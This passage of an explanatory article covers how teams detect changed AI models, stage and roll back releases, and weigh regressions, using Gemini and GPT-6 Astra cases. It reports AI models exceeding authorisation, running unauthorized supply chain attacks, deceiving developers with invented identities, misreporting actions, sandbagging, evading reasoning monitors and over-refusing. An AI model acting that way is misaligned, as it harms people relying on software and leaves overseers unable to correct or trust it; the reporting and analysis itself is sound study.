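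The decimals in the first two rows show how well each method ranks changed models above unchanged ones (guessing would give 0.5). The rows come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Log-probability tracking works only on endpoints that return probabilities, and 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. Another approach, item response theory, can detect swapped models from their patterns of answers.

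B3IT shows how the two kinds of error trade off. Suppose a model is tied between two tokens and picks each half the time. Even if the model hasn't changed, three new samples will all be the same 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time, which would wrongly suggest that the tie had broken. Ten samples reduce this to 0.2% but cost more than three times as much. B3IT takes three samples on each of five prompts and averages the differences. In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues counted only shifts that lasted at least four days, and found eight. One matched a provider's announcement in its public changelog that requests for a Mistral model now went to a different, larger model.

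In its trials, Stability Monitor immediately detected every change except a small one in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 checks to find. In live monitoring, one provider confirmed that it had switched hardware at the time of an alarm. Another provider's service varied so much that nearly every check looked like a change. Miao and colleagues found that changing the system prompt or a setting can set off their test even if the model is the same. This makes it harder to prove that a reseller has swapped models, but the shop would want to know about either change.

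These detectors would have caught only some of the problems in the three cases. They would probably have shown that GPT-4o had changed in April 2025, but not that it had become sycophantic. In the misrouting case, when 0.8% of requests were affected, a check of 250 requests would have included about two misrouted ones, too few to notice. At 16%, it would have included about 40. Short probes would also have missed Claude Code's forgetfulness, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the probes and answer them with the old model. An alarm is therefore a reason to run the full safety and regression tests, which are still needed when there is no alarm.

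### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a team gives the new version to a small share of users, compares their results with everyone else's, and expands the share if nothing goes wrong. The shop could start with 1% of its customers, chosen at random. Both versions would then run during the same holidays, promotions and provider faults, which might not be the case if the shop compared one month with the next. Each customer should keep the same version throughout, so problems that build up over several conversations have time to appear.

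The first stage of a rollout is a weak test for rare failures. If the shop has 100,000 conversations a day, a first stage with 1% of them covers 1,000. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day, and one that occurs once in 10,000 has a 10% chance, which rises to 50% after a week. After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic promised such waiting periods, which it calls soak periods, and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the agent less capable.

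A staged release catches a regression only if the team watches a measure that reveals it. OpenAI's A/B test was in effect a first stage, and its results encouraged the company to go ahead with the full release. Teams also have to stage changes that don't look like releases, such as the routine load-balancing change that worsened Anthropic's routing fault.

A rollback returns users to the previous version. The team should practise rollbacks and decide beforehand which results will trigger one and who can order it. If the old version is known to be acceptable, the team can reasonably roll back on weaker evidence than it would require for a release. For example, Anthropic rolled back its token-selection code for Sonnet 4 even though it had been unable to reproduce the fault on that model.

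Going back to the old version also brings back its faults. If the shop removes its new sentence about account data because the agent is refusing too many customers, the agent will start leaking addresses again. It may be safer to send account questions to staff while the engineers write a better instruction. The team could also make a quick edit to the system prompt, as OpenAI did on the Sunday night, but that creates a new version they have had little time to test.

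Rolling back the software doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. The shop would still have to find any wrong refunds, correct the orders and delete false notes from the agent's memory. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the shop can restore only its own prompt and tools, so it should test a fallback model while the old one is still available.

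## What do developers do when a new version is better in some respects and worse in others?

A rollback deals with a regression that has already reached users, but developers often find regressions before release. If the new version beats the baseline in other ways, they have to decide whether the gains outweigh the loss. In four examples from 2025 and 2026, Google and OpenAI released three versions and withheld one.

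### Gemini 2.5 Flash

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash in April 2025 and made the model generally available by late June. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares both versions with the older 2.0 Flash on automated tests. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Measure | Better if | April preview | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text replies that break safety policy | Lower | +4.1 | +8.7 |
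| Violations across several languages | Lower | −0.5 | +1.6 |
| Violations in replies about images | Lower | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Tone of refusals | Higher | +10.1 | +12.7 |
| Following instructions while staying safe | Higher | +30.1 | +33.5 |

Google says it trained the model to follow instructions more closely, so the model now engages with prompts that earlier models may have wrongly refused. Staff read the flagged replies and judged that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives or "not egregious". The genuine losses mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work, such as historical fiction. Evaluators outside the development team also ran tests, using prompts they keep from that team, and found content safety similar to that of 2.0 Flash. Google's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed these evaluators' data and made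 the release decision.

The explanation is plausible, since a model that refuses less will usually break more rules. But false positives can explain an increase only if the grader makes more of them on the new version. If it wrongly flags 5% of replies from both versions, the difference between them stays the same. The grader might make more mistakes on 2.5 Flash, because that model answers more borderline prompts, but Google doesn't say how many of the extra violations were false.

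The card also gives changes without the underlying rates, so an increase of 8.7 points could mean a rise from 1% to 9.7%, almost tenfold, or from 30% to 38.7%, less than a third. It gives no margins of error, although Google says it expects these results to vary.

Google's next two Flash models improved on this measure. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that text violations fell by 3.1 points from 2.5 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports a further fall of 3.9 points from 3 Flash. Adding these changes to the earlier increase from 2.0 to 2.5 Flash leaves 3.5 Flash 1.7 points worse than 2.0 Flash. The two improvements may therefore not have undone the original regression, though the sum is only suggestive because Google revises its tests between cards.

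### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the model better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and supports the claim with several new tests.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way past a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
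| Attacks a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes an unwanted outcome in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Follows improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Misbehaves seriously in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after finishing Astra's training, so it can't have trained the model on them. For the last row, it replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks with both models. An AI monitor flagged 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and 34 of Astra's for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. If the flags are independent, the difference is about 3.8 standard errors. Astra received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in one category, searching for credentials.

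The same card reports that Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Astra's contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. When OpenAI told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitor detecting it. OpenAI still released Astra because it did better on the alignment tests, and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools outside the company. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as warning that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment".

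The better and worse results are connected, because the monitor in the replays judged the models partly by their written reasoning. Suppose it caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's. Both models would then have misbehaved about 81 times, and the apparent improvement would be entirely due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. A gap that wide is unlikely, since deleting data is visible in an agent's actions, and OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions can be recognised without the reasoning. But a fall in flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour when the new version's reasoning is harder to read.

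### The UK AI Security Institute's opposite result

AISI tested whether models would carry out supply chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack in AISI's simulation, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, though nobody had asked for any of this. AISI says Astra does such things more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

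Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The percentages could come from as few as 48 independent runs per model, with 14 attacks for one model and 3 for the other, and even then p would be about 0.006. However, the set-ups differ in several ways.

| | OpenAI's planted target | OpenAI's replays | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The hardest problems in a hacking benchmark | Ordinary coding work by OpenAI's staff | Hard hacking problems after failed attempts |
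| Forbidden action | Attacking a service placed beside the task | Any of 11 kinds of misbehaviour | Attacking software projects on a simulated internet |
| What counts | A substantial attack, successful or not | A serious flag from the monitor | A completed attack |
| Safeguards | No production safeguards | Production harness and system prompt | Filters against cyberattacks switched off |

Both hacking tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so safeguards can't explain why their results conflict. Neither test measures the rate in the product customers use, where those safeguards are meant to block such attacks.

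Differences in skill may explain part of the gap, because a model has to be both willing and able to complete an attack. If GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra had each tried in 30% of runs, and Sol had succeeded one time in five while Astra nearly always succeeded, the rates would have been about 6% and 29%. Astra is certainly better at hacking. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra completed AISI's hardest simulated network attack in all 11 uninterrupted runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But AISI also found that Astra engaged more often in a range of unsanctioned activity, some of which, such as inventing a false identity, takes little skill, so Astra was probably more willing as well.

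**The wording of the rules** made a large difference. According to the system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% is lower than the later 29.2%, presumably because AISI set up or counted the runs differently. Help Net Security's headline that Astra attacked "despite being told not to" fits the rare cases better than the common ones. In OpenAI's tests of refusals and warnings, the agent has just met a clear barrier. Astra may respect stated limits but be worse at inferring unstated ones, although it also left OpenAI's planted target alone without an explicit ban.

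**The lack of a human supervisor** may have made Astra's results worse. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The two older models never asked. Astra would presumably have stopped in some of those runs if a supervisor had said no, but an agent that works overnight has no supervisor available to answer.

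**Astra's awareness of the simulation** could distort either result. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, so it may have attacked because it believed nobody would be harmed. It may also have ignored OpenAI's planted target because it recognised a trap. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a similar difficulty. In its simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour are little evidence of its alignment.

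A model's belief that its surroundings are fake offers little reassurance, because the belief can be wrong. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their task. In October 2026, AISI published an examination of one of its own incidents, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorized supply chain attack.

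The two findings are compatible. Astra seems less likely than its predecessor to overstep in ordinary work, but more likely to complete a serious attack when it has a hard hacking task, unclear limits and no supervisor. OpenAI's workplace tests are more relevant to the shop. A company that leaves security agents running unattended should give more weight to AISI's result, and should state in its instructions exactly which systems the agent may access.

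### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says the model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

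Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported its actions. Jain presented the gain and the loss as a trade-off, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. The persistence that helps an agent work around a broken link can also lead it to bypass restrictions meant to stop it. OpenAI wouldn't say whether it would keep testing the model internally.

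OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting its work. It was also better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and showed more evaluation awareness.

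Resistance to jailbreaks had also declined. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the model refuses, which partly restored that resistance. It also expanded its monitoring and restricted access to the configuration that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. Customers who do legitimate security work should rerun their ordinary requests before switching, to check whether the new version wrongly refuses any.

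OpenAI withheld 6.1 and released 6.2, although both had become worse at honest reporting. The obvious difference is that 6.1 also exceeded its authority. The fault in 6.2 may also have been milder, or OpenAI may have been willing to tolerate more in a model that cost so much less to run. Jain's public remarks about 6.1 contain no scores, so outsiders can't tell which of these mattered.

Testers disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra as well. It scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's high-level biology tests, which measure knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Two outside testers got different results: Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found both improvements and declines. A decline would be good news if the model had become less able to help make a weapon. thezvi suspects instead that it recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, which is possible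 but hard to confirm from scores alone.

### Four rules for deciding

None of these decisions followed a published formula. The table applies four possible rules to them, using a margin of five percentage points for the third.

| Version | No regression anywhere | A floor for each measure | A five-point margin | Judgement on the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Withhold | Can't tell without the rates | Withhold | Google released it |
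| GPT-6 Astra | Withhold | Depends on whether AISI's test has a floor | Release on OpenAI's alignment tests, withhold on AISI's | OpenAI released it with more monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Withhold | Withhold | Can't tell without the scores | OpenAI withheld it |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Withhold | Depends on the floors | Depends on the size of each loss | OpenAI released it after a partial repair |

**No regression anywhere** is the easiest rule to state and would have stopped all four releases. Taken literally, it would also stop releases because of noise. GPT-6 Astra scored lower than its predecessor on a test of hateful requests with images, but OpenAI found that the difference was not statistically significant. Counting only significant drops helps, but a team that tracks 50 measures will usually still get false alarms. The rule is also less cautious than it looks, because users keep the old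 version and its known faults while they wait for one with no regressions.

**A floor for each measure** may have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, judging by Jain's mention of a "bar". OpenAI also now requires its models to pass certain alignment tests before its own staff can use them. The result depends on which measures have a floor. If OpenAI had required models to complete no attacks in AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra (29.2%) would have failed, but so would GPT-5.6 Sol (6.3%), which OpenAI had already released. The version already in use can therefore fail too, and the team then has to decide what to do about it.

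**A tolerated margin** allows small losses, as in the non-inferiority tests described earlier. Whether a version passes depends on the baseline as much as on the margin. The general release of Gemini 2.5 Flash was more than five points worse than 2.0 Flash on both text and images, so it would have failed a five-point margin even before allowing for uncertainty. It was only 4.6 points worse than its own April preview on text and 3.3 points worse on images, so it would have passed on both against that baseline. A fixed older baseline is useful because it can reveal small losses that add up over several versions.

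Both companies appear to have relied on **overall judgement**, perhaps together with unpublished floors. Judgement can account for things that a formula leaves out. Google's reviewers considered how severe the extra violations were as well as how many there were, and OpenAI could weigh a loss of monitorability against better behaviour and wider monitoring. The weakness is that people who want to release a product can nearly always find a reason to. OpenAI also relied on judgement when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which it withdrew within days.

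The shop could set floors for leaked addresses and double refunds, allow margins for over-refusal and formatting, and leave tone to the manager. It should also decide who may set a rule aside. If the manager can override a margin but not a floor, and must write down the reason before the release, the engineers can later check whether it was a good one.

### Reporting what got worse

thezvi, writing about GPT-6.2 Astra, complains that OpenAI shows too little curiosity about the places where scores fell, since it should have some idea why. The cause matters because it affects what happens next. If Gemini's extra violations came from training it to follow instructions, more of that training would probably bring more violations. If they came from a faulty grader, Google could fix the grader and leave the model alone.

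It is fair to ask developers to explain why a new version changed, and they do sometimes investigate. OpenAI looked into why GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning and found that this control grew during reinforcement learning, alongside the model's ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning. The company is fairly confident that it didn't cause the change by directly grading the reasoning, and quite confident that the model's design isn't responsible, but it hasn't found the cause. A newly trained model combines many changes, and testing each one separately could require retraining the model, so developers sometimes won't know what caused a difference.

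Customers can act on a disclosed regression even if nobody can explain it. Once the shop knows that GPT-6.2 Astra tends to leave obstacles out of its reports, it can check the refunds the agent reports as completed against the payment records. Disclosure also helps outside testers decide what to test. AISI built its supply chain test from recent cases in which models had attacked real software projects, and it considers such information valuable for assessing new models.

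A company that publishes a table with regressions marked in red risks bad headlines that a competitor avoids by staying silent. Google still marks its regressions, now in orange. Publishing details of a jailbreak could also help attackers, but the change in its success rate would help them much less than the prompts would. If all developers used a common format, disclosure would put a company at less of a disadvantage, because readers would notice when another company left the table out.

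The reports also need correcting. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card several times in September 2026. On 9 September it expanded the section on the limits of its alignment tests, stressing that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. On 22 September it corrected health scores from a misconfigured test and added results for two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It had changed some of its alignment tests by then, so it also published Astra's results on the new versions of those tests, which gives readers a usable baseline. The card has a dated list of changes at the top, which anyone who chose Astra based on the first edition would have to go back and read.
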